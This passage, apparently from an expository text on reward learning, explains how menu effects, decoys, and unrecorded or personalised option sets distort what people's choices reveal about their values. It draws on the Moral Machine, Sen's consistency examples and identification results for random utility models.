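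Edits also depend on how much work people are willing to do. A grieving user who wanted a religious answer might add one line about prayer to a secular reply, or close the chat without changing anything. The edit would show that she wanted some mention of faith, but not whether she would have preferred an entirely religious answer.

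## Experiments that change the options people are given

An edit shows that one person wanted something the menu lacked. Experimenters can look for such gaps more systematically by asking two groups the same question, offering one group an extra option, and comparing their answers.

The extra option can let people choose what they wanted all along, as the polite round would for Ben. It can also change how they weigh the old options against each other, or people can learn something from it, such as that the robot can enter the intensive-care ward. If people only move to the new option, their answers may still come from one fixed ranking. If they switch between two of the old options, their choice between those two depends on what else is on offer, which is called a menu effect.

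### An option to treat lives equally

The Moral Machine is a website about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. Each question shows two outcomes, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, and visitors click the one they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

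The questions varied nine factors, including age, gender, fitness, social status and the number of people. The estimated effect of age was 49 percentage points, which is the rate at which visitors spared young characters minus the rate for old ones, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. Visitors also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and many people over few. They had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status.

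The preference for the young conflicts with official German guidelines from 2017, which prohibit distinctions based on age or other personal features. Visitors who agreed with the guidelines had no option to reject these distinctions.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how adding a third option changes people's choices about whom a self-driving car should save. In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered eight questions, each about a single factor. The researchers randomly assigned 1,129 of them to choose which of two groups the car should save, and their answers closely matched those on the Moral Machine. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the groups were women and men, 87.7% of people with two options saved the women, while 97.9% of those with three chose equal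 treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer.

A single ranking can explain both results. Someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last will choose to save women when given two options and choose equal treatment when given three. Those choices satisfy condition alpha, so the third option may have revealed a preference people already had. The forced choice also measured a real preference. Most people who wanted equal treatment must have leaned toward saving women, or the group with two options would have split about evenly. But the 87.7% doesn't show how little that leaning mattered to them compared with equality.

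People might have liked the third option just because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore asked 843 other Americans, and this time the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). However, 53.1% preferred to save people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

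In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other's also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. This question was itself a forced choice, since someone who wanted age to count but not gender or status could not choose that.

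Awad and colleagues (2020) pointed out in their reply that the new wording had changed the results. On half of the questions, the share of people choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first. They suggested an equally accurate description of this option that would sound even worse, in which the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

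They also argued that visitors to the Moral Machine could express a belief in equality by ignoring a factor. Every scenario involved at least two factors, so a visitor who thought age irrelevant could decide on other grounds. If millions had done so, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero. This is a fair answer to the objection that the method cannot detect indifference to age, but we cannot tell from the average how many visitors ignored it. The gap would be 49 points if every visitor saved the young about three times in four, or if 49% of visitors always saved the young and the rest ignored age.

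The Moral Machine also let visitors state their preferences directly. After thirteen decisions, they could open a page with a slider for each factor and move it toward the group they wanted to favor. The midpoint stood for equal treatment, with no wording to make it sound good or bad. Awad and colleagues analyzed the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider. Equality was the most common position for gender and fitness, which fits the weak preferences in the main experiment. It was not the most common for age and obeying the law, where answers leaned clearly toward the young and the law-abiding. Only social status gave conflicting results, because visitors had favored high-status people in their decisions but mostly set the slider to equality.

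The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier decisions, which could have biased the answers toward those decisions. But the pattern was the same when the researchers counted only the sliders users moved.

### What equal treatment would have a car do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" only rules out certain reasons for a decision and leaves open what the car should do. A car that ignores gender still has to hit someone, and it could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two groups from one accident to the next.

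They offered 102 people these rules as the third option, one at a time, in dilemmas about gender, age and social status. People chose an impartial rule 68% of the time. Staying on course was the most popular, at 76%, followed by random choice at 67% and alternation at 61%. Some people may have chosen to stay on course because they dislike having the car act to kill someone, rather than because they want it to be impartial.

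| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering the feature (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differed, so wording may not account for all of the decline. Still, the results for gender hardly depend on how researchers ask. Bigman and Gray were right that two-option questions had hidden a widespread wish for cars to ignore gender, and the slider responses support this. Awad and colleagues have the stronger case on age. Slider responses favored the young, and in the small study by Paulo and colleagues, support for ignoring age fell below half once people saw what the car would do instead. The results for social status fall between those for gender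 and age, with 74% of people in that study choosing an impartial rule.

Most reward learning has trouble accounting for the popularity of random choice. Under the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms, a random draw between two outcomes can be no better than the better outcome. So if someone strictly prefers the draw, no set of weights on the outcomes can represent her values. Paulo and colleagues' results don't prove that anyone has this preference, because a person who finds the two outcomes equally bad could also pick the draw. Researchers could test for it by giving one of the victims a small chance of survival. Anyone who still prefers the draw must value the fairness of the procedure itself.

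Paulo and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that suggest people value fairness. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz found in 2021 that people preferred random outcomes even when they had real incentives. In the same year, De Freitas and Cikara found that cars programmed to kill members of one social group provoked more outrage than cars that chose at random, even among people who did not favor that group.

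### Decoys

An option can also affect choices when almost nobody wants it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between options within six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. Each option had two attributes. For example, one beer was 80 cents cheaper than another, which scored 20 points higher for quality.

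The researchers then added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the original two, called the target, but not clearly worse than the other. If the target was the cheap beer, a decoy might score 10 points lower for quality without being any cheaper. Under Boltzmann choice and most other standard models, adding an option can't make people more likely to choose one of the existing options. Yet 44% of students chose one of the cars without a decoy, and 66% chose it when a decoy made it the target.

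Different students saw those two menus. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without decoys, the effect was much weaker, with the targets' share at 56% with decoys and 53% without. The students changed about a fifth of their choices between target and competitor, and 63% of those changes were in the direction expected if decoys draw people to the target. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier choices.

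The car data would mislead a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice. With β = 1, the learner would infer from a 44% share that the car is worth 0.24 points less than its competitor, and from a 66% share that it is worth 0.66 points more. Its ranking of the two cars would therefore reverse depending on which menu people had seen.

Huber and colleagues suggest several explanations. A very low-quality decoy widens the range of quality on the menu, which may make the competitor's advantage look smaller. The target is also easy to compare with the decoy, so people who want to save effort may choose the winner of that comparison. Or people may assume that every option on a menu is popular with somebody, and so take a decoy that resembles the target as evidence that people like such products. That belief may be false, but it could change their choices without changing how they weigh the attributes.

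Later researchers have questioned how often decoys work. In 2014, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appeared readily when numbers described the products, but not when people experienced the products or saw an attribute, for instance in a picture. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found reliable effects in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy cannot be expected to work if people don't notice that it is worse than the target, already strongly prefer one of the other two options, or dislike the options altogether.

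But the effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, Landry and Webb (2019) cite experiments and field data in which the other options on a menu changed people's preferences. They find such effects in choices among lotteries as well as consumer goods. Decoys seem able to change choices under the right conditions, but we shouldn't assume that they usually do.

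How much decoys influence a person's choice among a robot's behaviors may depend heavily on how the developers present them. A person who watches video clips is like Frederick, Lee and Baskin's participants who looked at pictures, so decoys may have little influence. If she instead reads that one round makes eight deliveries with four noisy minutes and another makes seven with five, the question looks much more like the ones in which decoys worked.

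### Compromises and near copies

People often avoid extremes, so an option can become more popular when a new one puts it in the middle. This is called the compromise effect. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When they offered another group a third camera at $470, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the cheapest.

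Adding a near copy of an existing option has a different effect, because most people who choose the copy would otherwise have chosen the option it resembles. Economists often illustrate this similarity effect with buses. Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city then adds blue buses that are otherwise identical. Boltzmann choice keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers fixed, so it predicts that a third of commuters will drive, a third will take red buses, and a third will take blue buses. But we would expect half to keep driving and the other half to split between red and blue buses.

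In that example, nobody has to change their mind about cars and buses. Huber and colleagues note that the similarity effect contradicts models in which each option has a fixed value or varies in appeal independently of the others. But models in which similar options rise and fall in appeal together can explain it.

Near copies are a practical problem for learned menus because some skill discovery methods produce duplicates. Suppose a robot has one polite round and ten fast rounds that differ only in which way it turns at the door. Half the users want a polite robot and half want a fast one, so 50% choose the polite round from the full menu and about 5% choose each fast round. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice would estimate that the polite round is worth 2.3 points more than any fast one, even though users would split evenly in a direct comparison between the polite round and one fast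 round.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, provide a way to write all these effects in one formula. They start with the value an item has by itself and add a term for every set of other items on the menu:

value of A on the menu = basic value of A + effects of single other items + effects of pairs of other items + ...

The effect of item K on A is positive if K is a decoy for A and negative if K is a near copy of A. A compromise effect appears in the terms for pairs of other items, because A is in the middle only when there is an option on each side of it. The Boltzmann choice model normally used in reward learning sets every term after the first to zero.

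### When the menu tells people something

A person may also have a good reason to change her choice when the menu changes. Suppose a guest at a party can take the last apple in a basket or nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If there were a second apple, she would take one. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) uses cases like this to challenge the idea that sensible people must satisfy condition alpha. The guest violates it because she would choose an apple from the larger menu but reject that same apple if the other were gone.

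In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea instead of staying away. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, however, she stays away, because she has learned from the offer what sort of person is inviting her. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957, in which a restaurant customer orders fish because he doesn't trust an unfamiliar kitchen with a steak. When the waiter adds that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, the customer decides this must be a good restaurant and orders the steak.

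Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish between these examples. Whatever is on the menu, the customer cares about how well the kitchen cooks steak, and the menu gives him evidence about that. The guest learns nothing from the second apple, but it changes what she would be doing if she took one, because her rule against taking the last apple refers to the menu itself.

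The same things can happen with a robot. A nurse may prefer the slow round to leaving the robot switched off. If her menu then gains a round that passes through the intensive-care ward, she learns that the robot can get in there and may decide to keep it off. Her earlier answer was sincere, but she believed then that the robot couldn't enter the ward. We could check this explanation by telling her about the ward without changing the menu. If she still switches, the information was responsible. This check would not work for the polite guest, whose choice depends on whether the basket actually holds a second apple.

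Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent from the choices alone. We also have to know something about the person's objectives, values or norms. The guest seems confused to an observer who has never heard of the rule about the last apple.

### Redescribing the options

Many theorists have replied that Sen's descriptions of the options leave out too much. If taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options, the guest never rejects anything she would have chosen from a larger menu. She wanted an apple she could take without being rude, and the smaller menu didn't include one.

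This reply makes consistency impossible to test if it is taken too far. If the description of every option included the whole menu, no option would appear on more than one menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that no choices could then violate alpha or the stronger consistency conditions, so satisfying those conditions would not be evidence of consistency.

They recommend including only the features that matter to the person. Taking an apple from a basket of two would count as the same option as taking it from a basket of three, because it isn't the last one in either case. If the guest took an apple from the basket of three but refused it from the basket of two, she really would be inconsistent. Bossert and Suzumura had proposed removing the options that a norm forbids and then checking the choices that remain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. A guest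 who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango even though he would leave the last pear.

All these methods require us to know which features or norms matter to the person before we can analyze her choices. *Intentional apple-choice behaviors* (Jullien, 2013) quotes a passage in which Sen, who had anticipated such redescriptions, calls them "quite hopeless" for judging consistency between menus, especially when an option's description changes with the menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think their own method supports Sen, because an observer can apply it only by looking beyond the choices to the person's concerns.

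Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, agrees that observers need this outside knowledge, but he doubts that reasonable people violate alpha once we describe the options as they see them. Someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake seems to violate it whenever a larger slice appears, but if we describe the slices by rank, she always chooses the second-largest. Baccelli also argues that the tea example depends on the order of events. If the offer of cocaine had come first, the guest would have refused a later invitation to tea alone, so her considered choices would be consistent.

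He then imagines that each of Sen's characters has a twin who makes the same choices but has different concerns. The polite guest is consistent, but a twin who doesn't care about manners and still refuses the last apple is not.

Both sides accept the need for this outside knowledge, and for someone trying to learn values, that agreement matters more than whether alpha holds. The designers of Ada and Ben's robot also need this knowledge to decide which features to measure, because people may care about what other rounds the robot could have done.

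Even a complete list of the options may omit something that affects the choice. Jullien imagines a dinner guest, Mike, who accepts the last apple when the host hands it to him but declines it when a drunken guest hands it over with a loud joke about good manners. Mike has the same options both times, to take the apple or take nothing, so including the menu in the description would not explain why he chooses differently.

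### Why a fixed menu hides menu effects

If everyone chooses from the same full menu, we cannot detect a menu effect from their choices. We can set each item's value to the logarithm of its share of choices, and Boltzmann choice with β = 1 will reproduce any set of shares exactly. This is true even if one item is a decoy that has moved a fifth of the choices from one option to another.

Pairwise queries vary the menu a little, since people see A with B and then A with C. If there are no menu effects and Boltzmann choice is correct, strengths of preference should add up. Ada prefers the fast round to the medium one by two points and the medium round to the slow one by one point, so she should prefer the fast round to the slow one by three points and pick it 95% of the time. If she picked it 99% of the time instead, the model would be wrong, but the cause could be either a menu effect or errors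 that don't follow the Boltzmann curve.

Pairwise queries cannot directly reveal a decoy or compromise effect, because each requires at least three items. If people will eventually use the system by choosing from a longer list, their answers to pairwise queries may be perfectly consistent and still fail to predict what they will pick.

Developers can test for this without adding anything to the menu. Ada's pairwise answers predict that she would pick the medium round 11% of the time if she saw all three rounds together. If she picked it much more often, the likely reason would be that it is the middle option. Five behaviors give 16 menus with at least three items, so developers can run many such tests. When her answers conflict, we can't tell from the data which better reflects what she wants, but a developer could show her the conflict and ask which choice she stands by.

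These tests only use options that are already on the menu. In a question about whether to save men or women, rearranging the two options doesn't let people choose to treat them equally. The Moral Machine's researchers could not learn from tens of millions of decisions how many people would choose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray found out, at least for one wording, by asking 1,223 people.

Some new options require no further training, such as alternating between learned rounds, choosing one by lottery or leaving the robot switched off. Developers can also describe a behavior the robot has not learned and ask whether people would prefer it. The results on age suggest caution about such answers, since support for ignoring age ranged from 41% to 77%, depending partly on the description.

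To measure the effect of a new option, developers should choose at random who sees it, as Bigman and Gray did in their main study. Otherwise the people who see the larger menu may already have different values from those who see the smaller one, and the resulting difference in their choices can look like a decoy effect even if nobody's choice depends on the menu.

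## Choice data from whole populations

Bigman and Gray could report what share of people chose equal treatment, but each participant in their main study saw only one version of the questions, so we don't know what any particular person would have answered to the other version. Most large collections of choices have this limitation. Sales records and clicks show how often a population picks each item, and researchers try to work out from these totals how many people hold each value.

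Economists usually do this with a random utility model. Each person has a fixed ranking and picks the highest item on offer, and rankings vary from person to person. The unknown is the spread of rankings, meaning the share of the population that has each one. The spread determines what we observe:

share choosing x from menu S = total share of people who rank x above everything else in S

Boltzmann shares always fit some model of this kind, so we can't tell from the shares alone whether people make mistakes or have different values. The InstructGPT labelers are an example of this ambiguity.

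Choices from a single menu show only what share of people rank each item first. With five behaviors, these shares provide four independent numbers, but 119 are needed to describe how people are distributed across the 120 possible rankings.

Outside knowledge about how people choose can help us learn more from a population's choices. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2026) assume that a population consists of hidden types and that we know something qualitative about how each type chooses. Total choices then identify how common each type is only if the types behave differently enough, a condition they express as a matching between types and items. A menu of five items can therefore separate at most five types.

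### Two populations with the same shares

The shares of people who choose each item from smaller menus add information. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak showed around 1960 that with three items or fewer, the shares from every possible submenu completely determine how common each preference ranking is in the population. With four items they may not, as Peter Fishburn showed with an example in 1998.

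Suppose a hospital robot can take the main corridor with a warning chime (a) or silently (b), or take a service tunnel with the chime (c) or silently (d). Everyone prefers the main corridor. Here are two possible populations:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Half the people rank | a, b, c, d | a, b, d, c |
| The other half rank | b, a, d, c | b, a, c, d |

In both populations, half the people choose a over b, and half choose c over d. If a menu contains any main corridor round, nobody chooses a tunnel round. The two populations therefore give the same choice shares on every menu of these four rounds, however many people we ask.

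In the first population, half the people like the chime in both places and half dislike it in both. In the second, half like it only in one place and half only in the other. The shares show how many people like the chime in each place, but not whether the same people like it in both.

This matters if the robot adapts to each person, but not if the hospital only wants to know which of the four rounds is most popular. Suppose a nurse has chosen a over b, and then the main corridor closes for repairs. She would want the chime in the tunnel if she belongs to the first population, and silence if she belongs to the second. Population data would also mislead a designer who wants to give each person one switch for the chime everywhere, because the switch would suit everyone in the first population and nobody in the second.

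### When the shares determine the spread

The shares do determine some facts about how people order the items. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that for any item x, we can find the share of people who rank a given set of items above x and all the others below it. Write q(x, S) for the share who rank everything outside S above x, and x above the rest of S. Then

q(x, S) = share choosing x from S − sum of q(x, T) over all larger menus T that contain S

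For example, half the people choose c from the menu of c and d, and nobody chooses c from any larger menu that contains both. So half the people rank a and b above c, and c above d. The same calculation shows that half put a first and b second, and half put b first and a second. We know how people split on the order of their top two options and of their bottom two, but not how many people hold each combination.

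Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, proved that a spread of rankings is the only one that fits the choice data unless it includes two rankings that have the same items in the top places but in a different order, and also order the remaining items differently. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, showed how to get from one fitting spread to any other by taking equal numbers of people from two such rankings, swapping the lower parts of their rankings, and repeating as needed.

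Turansick notes that with four or more items, Boltzmann shares never determine a unique spread, because they fit a population in which every ranking occurs. Suppose four behaviors are equally popular on every menu. All 24 rankings may be equally common, but the shares would be the same if only a certain 12 existed, each held by a twelfth of the population, or if only the other 12 did. So we can't tell from the shares which rankings people hold.

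One way to recover uniqueness is to rule out some rankings in advance. Chambers and Turansick (2024) showed in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* that, with n items, a model that guarantees a unique spread can allow at most (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2 rankings.

| Items | Possible rankings | Most the model can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

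With nine items, we would have to assume that more than 99.5% of the possible rankings don't occur. This limit applies to models that only specify which rankings people may have, not to models such as Boltzmann choice, which restrict how common the rankings are.

Strong restrictions are sometimes plausible. Suppose everyone counts a delivery as one point, and people differ only in how much they dislike noise. As the weight on noise rises, any two behaviors swap order in the ranking at most once, which economists call the single-crossing property. Five behaviors can then have at most 11 rankings, and the shares identify how common each one is. But someone who likes a chime in the corridor and hates it in the tunnel doesn't fit on a single scale of dislike for noise. If such people exist, the model's estimates for the population will be precise but wrong.

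Chambers and Turansick also consider a case in which the items form a circle and each person ranks them in order around it, starting from their favorite. Majority votes can then form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. The spread of rankings is still easy to recover from the share of people who choose each item from the full menu alone, because everyone with the same favorite has the same ranking.

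### Following the same people, and offering lotteries

We could also distinguish Fishburn's two populations by asking each person to choose between a and b and also between c and d. Everyone who chooses a also chooses c in the first population, but d in the second. Two separate surveys of different people would not reveal this difference, however large they were. A dataset must therefore keep a code for each respondent, because the totals for each question don't show which answers came from the same person.

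People must have the same tastes when they answer both questions. Occasional mistakes would weaken the connection without removing it. If everyone gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each question, 82% of the first population would choose the chime both times or silence both times, compared with 18% of the second.

Lotteries can reveal the connection even if each person answers only one question. Suppose the chime matters equally to everyone and equally in both places. We offer each person a choice between two lotteries. The first gives even odds of a and c, the two rounds with a chime. The second gives slightly better than even odds of b, and otherwise gives d. In the first population, half the people like the chime everywhere and take the first lottery, while the other half take the second. In the second population, the chime's advantage in one place cancels its disadvantage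 in the other, so everyone takes the second lottery for its slightly higher chance of the main corridor.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries identify the full distribution of preferences in a population if everyone satisfies the von Neumann and Morgenstern axioms. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains that such choices reveal how every weighted combination of people's values varies across the population. It also extends the result to a model of people who are averse to disappointment.

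The axioms are hard to drop altogether. In *Random Non-Expected Utility*, Lin (2020) constructed pairs of populations that violate the independence axiom and have different preferences but make identical choices among lotteries. In another of Lin's examples, the population's choices satisfy the axioms even though no individual satisfies them. Following the same people across choices helps here too. For one class of preferences over lotteries with three prizes, Lin showed that recording each person's choices from three pairs of lotteries is enough to recover how preferences are distributed in the population.

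### Choices from menus never offered

We can sometimes predict a population's choices without knowing exactly how rankings are spread across it. In 2007, Charles Manski asked what choices from some menus reveal about choices from menus nobody has faced. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes his method. We list every possible ranking of the options and find all the spreads that reproduce the observed shares of people choosing each option. We then use linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing a sum under constraints, to find the smallest and largest share that any of those spreads predicts for an option on the new menu. Manski assumed nothing about the spread except that people's rankings were unrelated to the menus they faced.

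Suppose 70% of staff at one hospital choose A when offered A and B. At another hospital, where tastes are the same, 60% choose B when offered B and C. At least 30% must prefer both A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C. The data don't limit this share any further, so between 30% and 100% would choose A over C. If all three were on offer, between 30% and 70% would choose A.

Boltzmann choice would give exact predictions of 78% for A over C and 58% for A from all three. Both lie inside Manski's ranges, so they fit the data, but their precision comes from the Boltzmann formula. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the formula is unreliable for new choices when people's values for different items are correlated, for example if people who like A also tend to like C.

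Manski's method can make predictions about new menus of familiar items, but it can't place an unfamiliar behavior in people's rankings, just as the nurse's answers couldn't place the sixth behavior in hers. The predicted share of people who would choose such a behavior could be anywhere from 0% to 100% unless we assume something about how it relates to the others, as the weighted-sum formula does.

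### Menus assigned according to taste

Manski's assumption that rankings are unrelated to menus often fails when a company decides what each customer sees. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food delivery platform. Half its customers prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. A third restaurant, Chiyo, serves expensive sushi that nobody orders online. The platform's software expects sushi lovers to be interested in Chiyo, so it shows Chiyo to 90% of them and to 10% of pizza lovers. Out of 1,000 customers:

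| | See Aki and Bella Napoli | See all three |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi lovers, who all order from Aki | 50 | 450 |
| Pizza lovers, who all order from Bella Napoli | 450 | 50 |
| Aki's share of orders | 10% | 90% |

Chiyo seems to be an extraordinarily effective decoy. Nobody orders from it, yet Aki's share is nine times as high when Chiyo is on the menu. But every customer has a fixed ranking, and half of them would order from Aki whichever menu they saw. The difference arises only because the software showed the two menus to different people. (This doesn't explain away decoy effects in laboratories, where researchers decide who sees which menu.)

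Wang proved that menus assigned in this way can produce any pattern of shares, even if everyone has a fixed ranking. For each combination of a menu and a choice, there could be a group of people who rank the chosen item above everything else and were shown that menu by the platform. If each group is as large as the number of people who made that choice from that menu, the groups reproduce the data exactly. So if we don't know how people came to see their menus, no set of shares can show that their choices are inconsistent.

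We can still learn something if we know how many people saw each menu. The goal is to find the share who would choose x from menu S if everyone saw S. Wang proved that this share lies between two limits:

lower limit = share of all people who chose x from a menu containing everything in S

upper limit = 1 − share of all people who chose another item in S when x was available

On the small menu, 50 people chose Aki, and another 450 chose it from a menu that also contained Bella Napoli, so 500 people prefer Aki to Bella Napoli. The other 500 chose Bella Napoli when Aki was available. Aki's true share on the small menu is therefore 50%, although only 10% of the people who saw that menu chose it.

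We know that 450 people would choose Aki from the large menu because they did. The 500 who chose Bella Napoli would not. The remaining 50 chose Aki from the small menu, and some of them might have preferred Chiyo. Aki's share would therefore be between 45% and 50%. Adding Chiyo cannot have raised that share, so the data rule out the apparent decoy effect.

The range for Chiyo is 0% to 50%. None of the 500 people who saw Chiyo ordered from it, but the other 500 had no opportunity to.

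No narrower range would be justified without further assumptions. To prove this, Wang treated the question as a transportation problem, like shipping goods from factories to shops. Each ranking supplies a certain number of people, and each combination of menu and choice needs a certain number. People can be assigned only to combinations where the choice is the one they would make from that menu. A distribution of rankings fits the data if the supplies can meet all the needs, and a 1957 theorem by David Gale gives the exact condition under which they can.

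### Exact answers from several markets

Data from several cities can replace the ranges with exact numbers under two assumptions. The platform must use the same rule everywhere, and a person's chance of seeing a menu must depend only on which item they would choose from it. The share of a city's customers who see a menu and choose x from it is then

observed share = chance that people who would choose x see the menu × true share for x

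The chance is the same in every city, but the true share varies. If we divide each observed share by the right chance, the results for all the items on a menu must add up to 100% in every city.

In the first city, 5% of all customers saw the small menu and chose Aki, and 45% saw it and chose Bella Napoli. Suppose the figures in a second city are 6% and 36%. Call the two unknown chances p for people who would choose Aki and r for people who would choose Bella Napoli. Then

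0.05/p + 0.45/r = 1 and 0.06/p + 0.36/r = 1

The only solution is p = 10% and r = 90%. Aki's true share is therefore 50% in the first city and 60% in the second.

We need at least as many cities as menu items, so the large menu requires three. Tastes must also differ enough between cities for each to supply an independent equation. If the solution contains an impossible value, such as a chance above 100%, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but we can't tell which.

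The second assumption is the more doubtful one for software that learns from a person's whole history. Two customers who would both choose Aki may have different histories and see different menus. Wang also leaves for later work the case where today's choices affect tomorrow's menus, as they do in many recommendation systems.

### When AI systems show people different candidates

This problem doesn't arise if everyone chooses from the same frozen menu of behaviors, or if the developers assign menus at random. It can arise when a chatbot adapts its candidate responses to information about the user, and the user then says which response is better.

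Suppose a chatbot offers a religious response about grief only to the 10% of users who have mentioned their faith, and 80% of them choose it. Everyone else sees only secular responses, so we know only that between 8% and 98% of all users would choose the religious one if offered it. The 80% figure probably overestimates its general appeal, while the share of all users who actually chose it, 8%, is just the lower limit.

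The problem can also occur without deliberate personalization. Participants in PRISM wrote their own opening messages, so someone who asked about prayer probably saw different candidate responses from someone who asked about tax, and the people who judged religious answers may not be typical. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, everyone who saw a given prompt saw the same responses.

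If developers can't assign candidates at random, they should at least record every candidate each person saw, including the ones nobody chose. Without that record, they can't calculate Wang's limits.

### When nobody recorded the menu

Many datasets record what people chose but not what else they could have chosen. A study of college enrollment may not include the other colleges that admitted each student, and hospital records may not show which alternatives a doctor offered. Even a complete list of options may not help if people considered only some of them. In all these cases, a choice reflects both what a person values and what was available or came to mind, as in the simulations where a robot assumed the wrong menu.

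Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone considered at least some minimum number of options. If there are five options and a person considered at least three, she overlooked at most two, so the one she chose must be among her three favorites. Which options people considered can depend on their tastes in any way.

This assumption restricts the possible distributions of preferences. Suppose a proposed distribution implies that A, B and C are the three favorites of 40% of people. If fewer than 40% of the population chose A, B or C, we can reject that distribution. The researchers keep every distribution that passes all such comparisons. The minimum must be at least two, as in Freer and Nosratabadi's stricter model.

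They applied the method to households choosing a deductible for car collision insurance. The deductible is the amount a household pays before the insurer covers the rest. They knew which deductibles the company offered, but not which ones each household considered. An agent might have quoted only some of them, or a household might have dismissed a high deductible because it lacked the cash.

The model can explain households' choices only if more than three in four households considered just some of the deductibles. Once the researchers allowed for this, ordinary expected utility theory with little risk aversion fit the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively risk neutral. Earlier studies had often found implausibly strong risk aversion, and many economists had responded by changing their theories of how people evaluate risky options. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that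 economists should also study which options people consider.

The figure of three in four depends on the expected utility model, so it isn't a direct measurement of inattention. Households might have considered every deductible but judged risks in a way that violates the model. To separate these explanations, we would need data on which options households considered, and the researchers recommend collecting it.

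Partial knowledge of the menus can also help. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, Epstein and Patel (2024) let a researcher start with a best guess about what each type of person chooses, given the menus they probably face, and then allow some fraction of cases, say 10%, to depart from that guess in any way. A fraction of 0% means trusting the guess completely, while 100% means knowing nothing about the menus, in which case almost any data fit some mix of types. A smaller fraction rules out more mixes, but if it is too small, it may rule out the true one.

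Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, consider populations in which the menus are known but both tastes and attention vary. They assume that the spread of tastes is the same for every menu, and that people become no more likely to consider exactly a given set of items when the menu grows. Either assumption alone would fit any data, but the two together are testable and allow researchers to recover part of the spread of tastes. The method compares choices across menus, so it would not help a developer who has only the choice totals from one fixed menu.
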